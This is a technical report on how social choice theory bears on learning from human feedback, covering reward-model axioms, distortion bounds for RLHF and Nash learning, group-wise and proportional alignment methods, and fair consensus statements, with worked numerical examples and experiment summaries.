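Suppose a reward model scores responses by a weighted sum of two features, detail and accuracy, and the weights are fitted to users' comparisons. Two thirds of users want both features equally. The other third want less detail and don't care about accuracy. The training data compare three responses with (detail, accuracy) of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The larger group ranks them in this order and the smaller group in the reverse order, so users split two to one on every pair. The best-fitting rewards are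 evenly spaced, at 0.94, 0.47 and 0. A weight of 0.47 on detail produces these rewards by itself, so accuracy gets a weight of zero.

Both groups prefer a new response at (0, 2) to one at (1, 0), which is less accurate and more detailed. But the reward model gives (0, 2) a score of 0 and (1, 0) a score of 0.47.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that rewards fitted with Bradley–Terry, or with a broad class of similar methods, can contradict a unanimous preference even when that comparison is in the training data. These methods can also fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the fitted rewards to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever some reward of the permitted form agrees with the majority on every pair. Ge and colleagues designed a variant of Copeland's rule that respects unanimous preferences and satisfies pairwise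 majority consistency, but it replaces the usual fitting procedure.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. The paper suggests thinking of the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Thousands of users will hardly ever agree unanimously, but one response can easily be both more helpful and less harmful than another, and giving the better response a lower reward is hard to defend.

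Hollender and Kraiczy propose changing the comparisons and keeping the fitting method. In the example above, no two training responses differed in accuracy alone, so the comparisons provided little basis for giving accuracy weight. If comparisons cover all directions in the feature space equally, and the distance between responses is the same in every pair, a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, but it can still violate majority consistency. No real dataset is this even, so they present reweighting and data selection as directions for research. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) credits them with a reweighting that enforces both axioms, which is more than Hollender and Kraiczy prove.

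Dong and colleagues study a limit that no choice of data removes. Suppose two thirds of users prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. To match these win rates, the reward for x would have to exceed that for y by ln 2, y's would have to exceed z's by the same amount, and z's would have to exceed x's, which is impossible. A reward model with crude features may treat some of these responses as identical, which hides the cycle but also loses real differences. Richer features recover those differences but expose more cycles. In experiments on three preference datasets, an intermediate number of features often gave the best fit.

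### What the average hides

Distortion compares averages, so it doesn't show who is worse off under a bad policy. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, calculate the effect on each participant separately. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They summarise a deployed model by its impact, which is how much of each feature its choices add on average, compared with choosing at random.

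Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two responses, one warmer by one unit and the other briefer by one unit. If it picks the warmer one 80% of the time, 30 percentage points more than a coin toss would, its impact is +0.3 for warmth and −0.3 for brevity. Someone who values a unit of warmth at 3 and a unit of brevity at 1 gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Someone who values them at 1 and 2 loses 0.3.

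Welfare is linear in the impact, so a developer can maximise total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. With these two people, always choosing the warmer response gives the highest total, with the first person gaining 1 and the second losing 0.5. If nobody may lose more than 0.1, the model can choose the warmer response at most 60% of the time, and the total gain falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Wojtowicz and colleagues also apply their method to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

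This kind of analysis needs an estimate of what each person prefers and how strongly. If the second person's values were 10 and 20 instead of 1 and 2, the model that maximises the total would always choose the briefer response. A few people with very large numbers can therefore decide the outcome, as with ballots that ask for exact utilities.

### One β and one scale for everybody

Choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in utility, so a careless user with strong preferences is indistinguishable from a careful user with weak ones. The distortion bounds for RLHF avoid this problem by giving everyone the same β, which is a strong assumption about users or paid annotators.

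Suppose half of the users value x at 1 and y at 0 but answer carelessly, with β = 1. The other half value y at 0.5 and x at 0 and answer carefully, with β = 5. Then y wins about 60% of comparisons, although x has twice the average utility of y. If all users had β = 5, x would win 53% of comparisons.

The guarantees still hold in a weaker form if β varies between known limits. Giving every user the highest β and shrinking the utilities of less careful users to match leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. This changes any average utility by at most a factor of the highest β divided by the lowest, so the distortion bound grows by at most the same factor. But if β ranges from 1 to 5, the bound for Borda rises from 5 to 25, which is a weak guarantee.

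The same person can also be more reliable on some questions than on others. Many people would only slightly prefer a response without a spelling mistake, yet would choose it nearly every time. The Bradley–Terry model would interpret this consistency as a strong preference. Conversely, someone may care a lot about getting the right medical advice and still be unable to tell which of two answers is right. Their errors then reflect the difficulty of the comparison rather than weak preference, so some of the extra information that makes Borda look good under noise may not exist.

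Like proportional fairness, distortion depends on where the zero of the utility scale lies, whereas users in the model respond only to differences in utility. Alipour and Goyal acknowledge this mismatch. If everybody values x at 0.01 and y at 0, x counts as infinitely better than y under distortion, even though each person would lose only 0.01 if y won. With β = 5, about 49% of votes would go to y.

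## Maximal lotteries in Nash learning from human feedback

RLHF rewards a response for beating whatever other responses are in the comparison data, so the winner can change when the data change. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average, without giving each response a single score. It uses the maximal lottery, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn described in 1984. NLHF's worst-case distortion is the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user.

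### A game between two lotteries

The margin of x over y is the share of voters who prefer x minus the share who prefer y. Maximal lotteries are defined through a zero-sum game in which two players each choose an alternative, possibly at random, and the first player's payoff is the margin of their alternative over the other player's. A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in this game, which means its expected margin against every other lottery is zero or more. The minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists, because the game is symmetric and so neither player has an advantage.

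If one alternative beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery picks it with certainty. This election has no such alternative because its majorities form a cycle.

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45% | a, b, c |
| 30% | b, c, a |
| 25% | c, a, b |

Here a beats b by 40 percentage points, b beats c by 50, and c beats a by 10. No single alternative is safe, so the lottery must mix all three, and each of them must break even against the mixture:

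- For a to break even, 40 × Pr(b) must equal 10 × Pr(c), so c is four times as likely as b.
- For b to break even, 50 × Pr(c) must equal 40 × Pr(a), so a is five times as likely as b.

The maximal lottery therefore picks a with probability 50%, b with 10% and c with 40%. In any cycle of three, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

Alternative c does well because it is the only one that beats a, even though it has the fewest first places and the lowest Borda score. A lottery without much c would lose to c. Borda elects a, although 55% of the voters prefer c to a.

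### From the voting rule to a training method

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes training language models this way. The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Unlike a reward model, which gives each response a single score, a preference model can represent a majority cycle. Training aims for a policy that wins at least half of the comparisons against any other policy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if nothing limits how far training can move the model, this policy is exactly the maximal lottery over all possible responses.

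In practice, NLHF keeps the policy close to a reference policy, as RLHF does, by playing the same game with both players restricted to policies within a set distance of the reference.

Munos and colleagues argue that NLHF reflects diverse preferences better than RLHF, and give an example with three responses and three types of user. The first type prefers y2 to y1, the second prefers y1 to y3, the third prefers y3 to y2, and each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If 32% of users are of the first type and 34% are of each other type, RLHF without a distance limit always gives y1. If the shares are 34%, 33% and 33%, it always gives y2. The maximal lottery's probabilities for (y1, y2, y3) change only slightly, from (34%, 34%, 32%) to (33%, 33%, 34%).

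Finding the equilibrium takes some care. A model that trains only against its current self can go round in circles when preferences do, from mostly a to mostly c to mostly b and back. Munos and colleagues prevent this with an algorithm called Nash-MD, which repeats three steps:

1. Blend the current policy with a little of the reference policy.
2. Find each response's win rate against this blend.
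3. Start from the blend and raise the probability of responses with high win rates.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" proves that the policy converges to the equilibrium of a game with a penalty for distance from the reference policy, and that the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so the developer samples one response from the current model and one from a blend of the current model and the reference policy, then uses the preference model's comparison of the two as the reward.

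Nash learning differs from Borda in its choice of opponent. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), another training method, works directly with win rates. Gölz and colleagues point out that IPO maximises the Borda score when the set of comparisons is fixed. When the compared responses come from the model being trained, IPO approximates the Nash equilibrium instead.

Munos and colleagues tried NLHF on a summarisation task, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version, which trained against a mixture of mostly the current model and a little of the initial one, beat an RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons. A version that trained only against the initial model beat the baseline in 15%. They say they meant the experiment to show that NLHF is practical, not that it is better, partly because the two methods relied on different learned models of preference. The experiment also used 2023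 models and one AI judge, so it doesn't show how NLHF would do on today's models or with users who disagree.

### Why the distortion is at most F

The theoretical case for NLHF is much stronger. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most F, which measures how far the Bradley–Terry curve is from a straight line. For β = 5, F is 2.53, so NLHF achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility.

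Let p be the NLHF policy and p* the allowed policy with the highest average utility. Since p* is one of the opponents that p has to withstand, p wins at least half of the comparisons between them. The linear bound from the analysis of RLHF holds for every pair of responses, so it also holds on average when p and p* each draw a response at random. With s = σ(β) − 1/2 and U for average utility,

0 ≤ win rate of p over p* − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) U(p) − s U(p*)

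Rearranging gives U(p*) ≤ F × U(p), because F is β/4 divided by s. That is the whole proof.

The Borda winner, by contrast, may lose to the best response head to head. The following example with β = 5, adapted from a construction by Gölz and colleagues, shows how much worse than the best response the Borda winner can be.

| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
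| 4.8% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.8% | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 91.4% | 0 | 0 | 0.021 |

In direct comparisons, a gets 50.05% of the votes against b and 51.6% against c, so NLHF chooses a. But c gets 50.12% against b, slightly more than a does. If b makes up 98% of the responses in the comparison data, c has the highest Borda score. RLHF without a distance limit then chooses c, although a's average utility is 3.3 times c's.

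The proof also shows that randomisation matters less here than in the models without noise. If some response beats every other by majority, choosing it with certainty achieves a factor of F. A lottery helps only when no such response exists, and even then Borda and Copeland stay within 2F. There is still a gap between single winners and lotteries. Alipour and Goyal prove that for large β, any deterministic rule that uses only win rates rounded to a fixed precision has distortion of at least about 5β/8, while F is about β/2.

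### Any reference policy and any mix of comparisons

The proof requires only that p and p* come from the same set of allowed policies, and that this set is closed and contains every mixture of its members, which ensures that an equilibrium exists. So the bound holds for every reference policy and every distance limit, and also for measures of distance other than the KL divergence.

How developers sample comparisons doesn't matter either, as long as they compare every pair often enough. The game uses the win rate of a over b, which stays the same whether that pair makes up half of the data or a millionth. In the earlier example where RLHF moved to a response 220 times worse than a, NLHF would use a's 73% win rate in direct comparisons and choose a.

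The "often enough" requirement is a problem in practice. In that example, c dominates the data, and only about one comparison in 500 billion would be between a and b. The theorem lets the number of comparisons go to infinity, but a real preference model would have to guess the result from similar pairs. Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time, so they don't analyze how good such guesses would be.

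Developers also usually penalise distance from the reference policy instead of setting a hard limit. The guarantee still holds, but only against policies no farther from the reference policy than the trained one. If the penalty is so heavy that training hardly changes the model, the guarantee means little because it covers only policies close to the reference policy.

NLHF's advantage over RLHF also depends on the data. Oko and colleagues' bound for RLHF with clipped rewards implies that NLHF is better by at most a constant factor when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

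### Why no method can guarantee less

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on F if each user makes only one comparison. In their construction, every win rate is exactly 1/2, so the win rates don't distinguish the best response from the many others.

In an example with β = 5 and 100 responses, about 4.8% of users value one response, a, at 1 and the other 99 at 0. The rest value a at 0 and the others at 0.02. The small group nearly always chooses a over a rival. The large group chooses the rival only 52.5% of the time, because it values the two almost equally. Overall, a wins half of its comparisons. The other responses also tie with each other, since every user values them equally.

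Yet a has an average utility of 0.048 and each other response has 0.019, so a is 2.53 times as good. Each person in the small group cares 50 times as much but has only about 20 times the effect on the win rate.

If a developer collects one comparison per user, the data look like fair coin tosses, whichever of the 100 responses is best. Any method must give at least one response a probability of 1% or less, and in the worst case that response is the best one, a. The method's average utility is then at most 0.0193, and its distortion is at least 2.49. With more responses and a weaker majority preference, this lower bound approaches F. More users and more computing power don't help, because the data contain no information about which response is best.

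### What a second comparison adds

If each user makes two comparisons, someone who chooses a over one rival is more likely to belong to the small group, and so more likely to choose it over another. If users' errors are independent, a wins both comparisons 26.2% of the time, while any other response wins both 25% of the time. With enough users, a developer could identify a from this difference.

But most sensible voting rules would not choose it. If the majority values the other responses at 0.021 instead of 0.02, a loses to every other response with 49.9% of the votes, which makes it a Condorcet loser. It still has 2.4 times the average utility of any rival. Gölz and colleagues show that every rule that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses, has a worst-case distortion of at least F, however many comparisons each user makes. Borda and maximal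 lotteries are both such rules.

So besides collecting more comparisons per user, the developer must use a method that takes into account which choices come from the same person, and must sometimes be willing to deploy a response that loses every majority vote. Deploying such a response seems right in this example, since the majority hardly cares. It would be much harder to defend in public if the developer estimated how strongly people feel only from a statistical model of their errors.

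### The majority can still take everything

NLHF's guarantee is about average utility, so NLHF can still give some people nothing. In the three-voter election from the start of the report, a1 beats a2 by two votes to one and a3 by three to none, so the maximal lottery always picks a1. If the voter who ranks a2 first cares only about a2, they get nothing, and the outcome has the worst possible proportional fairness. The proportionally fair lottery would pick a2 with probability 41%.

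In the example of Munos and colleagues, the lottery gives every type of user a share because the three preferences form a cycle. But when a consistent majority prefers one response to all the others, the maximal lottery always picks that response, however large the minority is. This weakens the claim that NLHF suits diverse preferences.

Limiting the distance from the reference policy leaves the minority's response some probability, but the amount is arbitrary. With two responses, an even reference policy and a limit of 0.2 on the KL divergence, NLHF gives the majority's response about 80% and the other 20%, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. In both cases, the best policy moves as far toward the majority's response as the limit allows. The minority's share therefore depends on the limit and the reference policy, not on the minority's size.

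### Separate guarantees for overlapping groups

Unlike a city choosing one budget for everybody, a chatbot can give different users different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use this freedom in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* to extend NLHF's guarantee to groups. Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), relies on what a chatbot provider knows about its users from settings, custom instructions and memory.

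If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run NLHF separately for each one. But a 50-year-old woman who works from home belongs to at least three groups and can receive only one policy. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group doesn't scale, because 20 groups can produce over a million combinations, most with hardly any data.

GLHF instead keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. All the lotteries start at the reference policy. For each user in the training data, the method does the following:

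1. Blend the lotteries of all the groups that the user belongs to, according to the groups' weights.
2. Draw one response from the blend and another at random from the remaining responses, and ask the user which is better.
3. Shift the lottery of each of those groups towards the winner and away from the loser, staying within the distance limit.
4. Raise the weight of each of those groups whose lottery favoured the winner more than the blend did, and lower the weight of the others.

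The final policy averages the blends from all rounds. The third step ensures that no fixed lottery does much better among a group's members than the group's own lottery, and the fourth ensures that the group's own lottery doesn't do much better than the blend. Together, these steps ensure that no allowed lottery beats the policy on average among any group's members, apart from sampling error. The proof for NLHF relied on the same property. The same linear bound then limits each group's distortion to F, relative to the best single lottery for that group.

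Distortion can even fall below 1, because the policy can vary within a group, while the benchmark uses a single lottery for the whole group. If half of a group wants only x and the other half only y, any single lottery gives an average utility of 1/2. A policy that can use people's other group memberships to tell the two halves apart gives an average of 1.

The bound also improves when a group's members agree. With β = 5, suppose the best single lottery for a group gives its members an average utility of 0.70, and they would average 0.72 if each got their own favourite response. With enough data, GLHF loses at most 1.53 times this 0.02 difference, so the group's members average at least 0.669 and its distortion is below 1.05. Groups that predict people's tastes well are therefore much more useful than others. Brodkey and colleagues show that F is again the best possible guarantee if memberships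 are unrelated to preferences.

Low distortion in every group doesn't guarantee low distortion in the whole population. For example, three equally large sets of users might all want the same response, with sets 1 and 2 forming one group and sets 2 and 3 forming another. A policy that gives that response only to set 2 has a distortion of 2 in each group but 3 in the whole population, because both groups count the same satisfied users. Adding a group that contains everyone solves this problem.

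The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. The constants are so large that with about 3,000 comparisons, four options and six groups, the smallest containing 14% of users, the proven bound on that group's sampling error exceeds the largest possible margin. The theorem guarantees nothing at that scale, so experiments are needed to determine whether GLHF works there.

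### Tests with coffee and blue skies

Brodkey and colleagues ran one such experiment with ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people scored four coffees from 1 to 5. They rescaled the scores to utilities between 0 and 1 and set aside 375 people to help choose the groups, which left 3,369. The six groups were everybody, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

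Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, in which the coffee with the higher rating won and a coin toss settled ties. The methods received these comparisons and the group memberships, but not the ratings. The researchers then used the ratings of people outside the training data to calculate each group's distortion. They took the worst group's distortion in each run and averaged it over many runs.

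They repeated the procedure with synthetic data. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, played 16 personas who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. As each persona, it rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Two of the answers were wrong.

| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
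| GLHF with everybody in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Even lottery | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, NLHF served the worst-off group less well than an even lottery over the four coffees. Its distortion for the whole population was only 1.005, so the average barely reflected this. Letting NLHF move farther from the even lottery improved the population's result but worsened the results for older people, women and people with little expertise, whose tastes tended to differ from the majority's. In the sky study, the even lottery did badly because it gave the two wrong answers a third of the probability.

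GLHF could choose which pairs to compare in these runs, while NLHF used random pairs, but this advantage explains little of the difference. With random pairs, GLHF's worst-group distortion in the coffee study was still only 1.09. GLHF's distortion also stayed well below NLHF's when the simulated choices contained Bradley–Terry noise. At β = 4 in the coffee study, it was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF.

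The size of the gain is harder to generalise. Brodkey and colleagues deliberately included groups whose preferences differed from the population's, which is where a single policy does worst, and they had explored the coffee data before choosing those groups. The results also depend on treating the lowest rating as zero utility and each further point as an equal gain for everybody. The synthetic study doesn't measure human preferences. The researchers compared GLHF only with methods that ignore groups, although others adapt to them. They didn't train a language model in either study, and picking from four coffees or six fixed answers is much simpler than writing a response to any prompt.

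GLHF also requires the developer to list the groups before training, and it protects the average member of each listed group. A minority within a group can still lose out, just as a minority of the population can under NLHF, unless the developer lists that minority too and can tell who belongs to it. Many users would not want a chatbot provider to know traits such as their religion or health.

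## Language models that represent a population in proportion

Under RLHF and Nash learning, a 60% majority can get its preferred response every time, and GLHF protects the other 40% only if the developer has listed them as a group. Other methods aim to make a model's responses, taken together, reflect how common each preference is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) call this distributional pluralism in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works. Developers can also aim to present the range of views people hold (Overton pluralism) or to follow a specified perspective (steerable pluralism). Many papers measure how far models are from a population's values, but *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few try to train a model's output distribution to match them.

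### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with an ensemble of reward models whose weights add up to 1. The ensemble is perfectly pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses to a prompt, the total weight of the models that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. It is ε-calibrated if the squared difference between that weight and that share averages at most ε over pairs of responses drawn from the language model before preference training.

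Suppose ten annotators rank three responses. Five rank them x > y > z, three y > z > x, and two z > x > y.

| | Prefer x to y | Prefer y to z | Prefer x to z | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten annotators | 70% | 80% | 50% | |
| One model: x, y, z | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.127 |
| Two models: x, y, z (weight 2/3) and z, y, x (1/3) | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0.016 |
| Three models: x, y, z (0.5), y, z, x (0.3) and z, x, y (0.2) | 70% | 80% | 50% | 0 |

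No other pair of models comes closer to the percentages than the pair in the table, although none of the ten annotators holds the ranking z, y, x. The method doesn't use data on who made which choice, and many different populations produce the same percentages, so it looks for any ensemble that reproduces them without trying to recover the real groups.

A small ensemble can represent a large population for the same reason a small poll can. If we draw k annotators at random and give each a model with weight 1/k, the ensemble's share preferring x to y behaves like the result of a poll of k people. When a share p of the population prefers x to y, the average squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The same limit holds for the average over all pairs, so at least one choice of k annotators meets it. Keeping the typical gap to 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01) therefore requires at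 most 25 models, and keeping it to 5 points requires at most 100, however many people there are.

A developer can't build the ensemble this way, because nobody observes an annotator's complete preferences. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is also NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exactly known percentages. Halpern and colleagues use a practical shortcut:

1. Train a reward model on the share of votes each response received, instead of only the majority's choice.
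2. Find the gaps between the vote shares and the current ensemble's shares.
3. Train another reward model on those gaps, add it to the ensemble, and adjust all the weights to make the error as small as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on held-out data stops falling.

They tested this on four datasets with several judgments per pair, training eight reward models on each dataset, all starting from Meta's Llama 3 8B. They compared ensembles of these models with an ideal single reward model that agrees with the majority on every pair. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models already had a smaller calibration error than the ideal single model, and the gains tapered off at around six. The models in each ensemble also ranked new responses differently.

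This benchmark treats a reward model's output on each pair as a yes-or-no answer. A single Bradley–Terry model also predicts the percentage of votes each response would get, and this prediction could be accurate. But a policy trained to maximise that model's reward would still favour the top response, which is a reason to use several models even if one could predict the votes.

The vote shares are rough estimates because the three datasets with human annotators have only 3.5 to 7.6 judgments per pair on average. With four judgments, the recorded share for an evenly divided population is typically off by 25 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues show that this noise adds the same expected amount to every ensemble's measured error, so with enough pairs it doesn't change which ensemble scores best.

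### Bounding group sizes from comparisons

Matching every pairwise percentage doesn't ensure that each response appears as often as people name it their favourite. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why with two populations. In the first, a third of people rank a, b, c, a third rank b, a, c, and a third rank c, a, b. In the second, two thirds rank a, b, c and one third rank c, b, a. In both populations, two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer a to c, and two thirds prefer b to c. But b is the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second.

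Pairwise data still give an upper bound on the size of each group. People whose favourite is b prefer it to every rival, so their share of the population can't exceed the lowest vote share b gets in any comparison. Kim and colleagues calculate this bound, u, for every response and make the response's probability proportional to it. Here u is 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b and c.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
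| Share who like it best, first population | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share who like it best, second population | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Probability under the rule | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Every group gets at least three quarters of its proportional share in both populations. In general, the guaranteed fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the bounds, and that sum is 4/3 here. A developer can calculate the fraction from the comparisons without knowing who belongs to which group.

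The rule satisfies four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** moving a response up in somebody's ranking never lowers its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everybody ranks x above y, then x is at least as likely as y.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each response's probability is at least α times the share of people whose favourite it is, where α is positive and may depend on the population.
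- **Population-bounded manipulability:** if people with the same favourite misreport their other preferences, that favourite's probability is at most γ₁w + γ₂. Here w is the group's share of the population, γ₁ is positive, and γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1.

The rule satisfies the last axiom with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1/2, so a group of 20% cannot push its favourite above 60%. Without a distance limit, RLHF and NLHF violate the last two axioms. Picking a random voter's favourite satisfies all four, with α = 1, but this rule can't be implemented from pairwise percentages alone.

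Kim and colleagues give an example of how a group can manipulate RLHF. Suppose 30% of people rank a, b, c, 45% rank b, a, c, and 25% rank c, a, b. Response a has the highest Borda score, so RLHF always gives a. If the 45% pretend to like a least, RLHF always gives their favourite, b, instead. Under the proportional rule, the same lie raises b's probability only from 36% to 45%, the group's share of the population.

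The guarantee gets weaker as the number of responses, m, increases. If every comparison splits evenly, any one response could be the favourite of half the people and the last choice of the other half. At least one response must have a probability of 1/m or less, so no method can guarantee α above 2/m. The proportional rule always achieves 2/m, because the bounds of any two responses add up to at most 1, so all m bounds add up to at most m/2. With 20 responses, this guarantees a group only a tenth of its share. In simulations where 1,000 people's rankings were noisy versions of a common one, the average guarantee for 20 responses was about a third.

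### A dial between proportion and majority

No rule can satisfy population-proportional alignment and also always choose a Condorcet winner. With a 60–40 split between two responses, the first requirement gives the minority's response some probability and the second gives it none. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter, here called b, and make each response's probability proportional to u × e^(bu). (They call it β, but it is unrelated to the Bradley–Terry β.) At b = 0 the split is 60–40. The majority's response has a probability of 92% at b = 10 and 99% at b = 20. As b grows without limit, the rule picks the response with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

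They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The table shows how often each method's recommendation beats a random film, and the smallest fraction of its proportional share that any group receives.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Worst-served group's fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule, b = 0 | 60% | 49% |
| Proportional rule, very high b | 78% | 0% |
| RLHF | 78% | 0% |
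| NLHF | 77% | 0% |

The results for language models are weaker. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on questions about favourite colours, using simulated preferences of 1,000 people over ten colours. At b = 0, the worst-served group still got only 9% of its proportional share, and the model beat the original in 62% of comparisons. A model trained with direct preference optimisation won 86% of comparisons but gave that group almost nothing.

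In a second test, GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences of groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different writing styles. The worst-served group's fraction rose from 38% to 50% for style, but only from 13% to 14% for expertise. Kim and colleagues blame noise from using GPT-4.1 to classify the responses and describe the results as initial evidence that the method scales.

### A few rankings that stand for many

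Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study which properties a small ensemble can preserve. A reward model orders responses, so they treat it as a ranking and ask how k rankings can represent n voters. Every n/k voters should count for one of the k rankings. They propose three axioms, which apply to every whole number t from 1 to k:

- **Positional proportionality:** if at least t × n/k voters place a candidate in their top ℓ, so do at least t of the k rankings, for every ℓ.
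- **Pairwise proportionality:** if at least t × n/k voters prefer one candidate to another, so do at least t of the k rankings.
- **Proportionality for solid coalitions:** if at least t × n/k voters have the same set of candidates at the top, in any order, so do at least t of the k rankings.

Suppose four voters rank three options. Two rank them a, b, c, one ranks them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b. Two rankings must represent all four voters, so any two voters who agree are entitled to one ranking.

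| The two rankings | Positional | Pairwise | Solid coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b and c, b, a | Yes | No | No |
| b, a, c and c, a, b | No | Yes | No |
| a, b, c and b, a, c | No | No | Yes |
| a, b, c and b, c, a | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first pair fails the pairwise axiom because three of the four voters prefer b to c, while both rankings put c above b.

There is always a set of k rankings that satisfies positional proportionality. One can build it by filling a table with k columns from the top row down, entering each candidate as often and as high as the axiom requires. One can then always rearrange the entries within each row so that every column is a complete ranking.

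Proportionality for solid coalitions is also always possible. Each ballot describes a path that starts with no candidates and adds them one at a time, from the voter's favourite to their last choice. Sending k/n units of flow along every voter's path meets all the requirements, though the flows may be fractional. A standard theorem about network flows then guarantees a whole-number solution, which gives k complete rankings. Both methods run in polynomial time. Halpern and colleagues prove the two results separately, so they don't show that the same k rankings can always satisfy both axioms.

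Pairwise proportionality can fail for any k of at least 2 when there are at least k + 2 voters. When k = 2, a comparison that half of the voters support must appear in at least one of the two rankings, and a unanimous one must appear in both. If these comparisons form a cycle, neither ranking can satisfy them all, so each must satisfy some of the non-unanimous ones. The counterexample has four voters and 24 candidates, and links four such cycles. Any ranking that satisfies the unanimous comparisons violates all the others in at least one cycle. The second ranking would then have to satisfy every comparison in that cycle, which is impossible.

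Such failures may be rare in small cases. An exhaustive search with four voters and two rankings found that a solution always exists for up to seven candidates. All three axioms are also compatible if the candidates lie on a line and each voter likes candidates less the farther they are from the voter's favourite in either direction.

The failure is consistent with the result that 25 reward models are enough for a typical gap of 10 points. That result limits the average gap over pairs, so a few pairs can be far off, whereas the axiom applies to every pair. Relaxing the axiom by a factor of 2 weakens it so much that any ranking and its exact reverse, used equally often, satisfy it whatever the voters think.

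### Fair lotteries over generated text

When people describe their opinions in their own words, there is no fixed list of alternatives. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies the core and Nash welfare to the text itself. It represents each participant by a language model prompted with that person's opinion, and defines the participant's utility for a statement as the probability that this model would produce it.

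The possible statements form a tree that branches at each token (a word or part of a word). Blair and Larson find the lottery over complete statements that has the highest Nash welfare and convert it into probabilities for each next token. This lottery is always in the core. For example, if it gives "Build it now" 30%, "Build it later" 50% and "Stop" 20%, the text begins with "Build" 80% of the time, and 62.5% of those texts end with "later". In a small test with 81 possible statements, no group could use its share of the probability to do better than this lottery. Groups could do better than the statement with the highest total utility, by a large factor when opinions were polarised.

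The main obstacle is the number of possible statements, which is about 7 × 10²³ for 50 tokens with three options each. If only some of them are considered, the lottery is still in the core relative to those statements. But the omitted statements might be the ones that everybody likes, so no constant factor bounds the loss of Nash welfare.

The measure of utility is also questionable. If each token has probability 1/2, a statement of 10 tokens gets about a thousand times the utility of one with 20, but people are unlikely to value statements this way. In a test with 42 people who rated five statements about abortion, the models' average probability per token matched the ratings better when the prompt contained more of the person's opinion. Blair and Larson call the correlation "somewhat low" even when the prompt contained the full opinion.

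A group often needs a single statement, so Blair and Larson search for the text that is best for the least satisfied participant. They measure dissatisfaction by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a participant's model would be choosing between at each step. Their best search method reached an average perplexity of 2.9 for the least satisfied participant, compared with 6.4 for choosing the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.7 for the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements and then holds a vote on them. The comparison favours the search because it directly minimised the measure used to judge it. The Habermas Machine also used a different language model to write its statements. Blair and Larson have no fairness guarantee for the single statement, and they recommend using it as an input to discussion instead of as a binding decision.

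Another option is a slate of statements that may contradict each other. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) introduced a procedure in which a language model writes statements and predicts how much each participant would agree with them. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, add a limit on the slate's total length. With 100 participants and 200 words, each participant's share is two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. The procedure first adds statements that enough participants would strongly support, and sets aside the supporters whose shares it has used. It then repeats this with lower levels of support.

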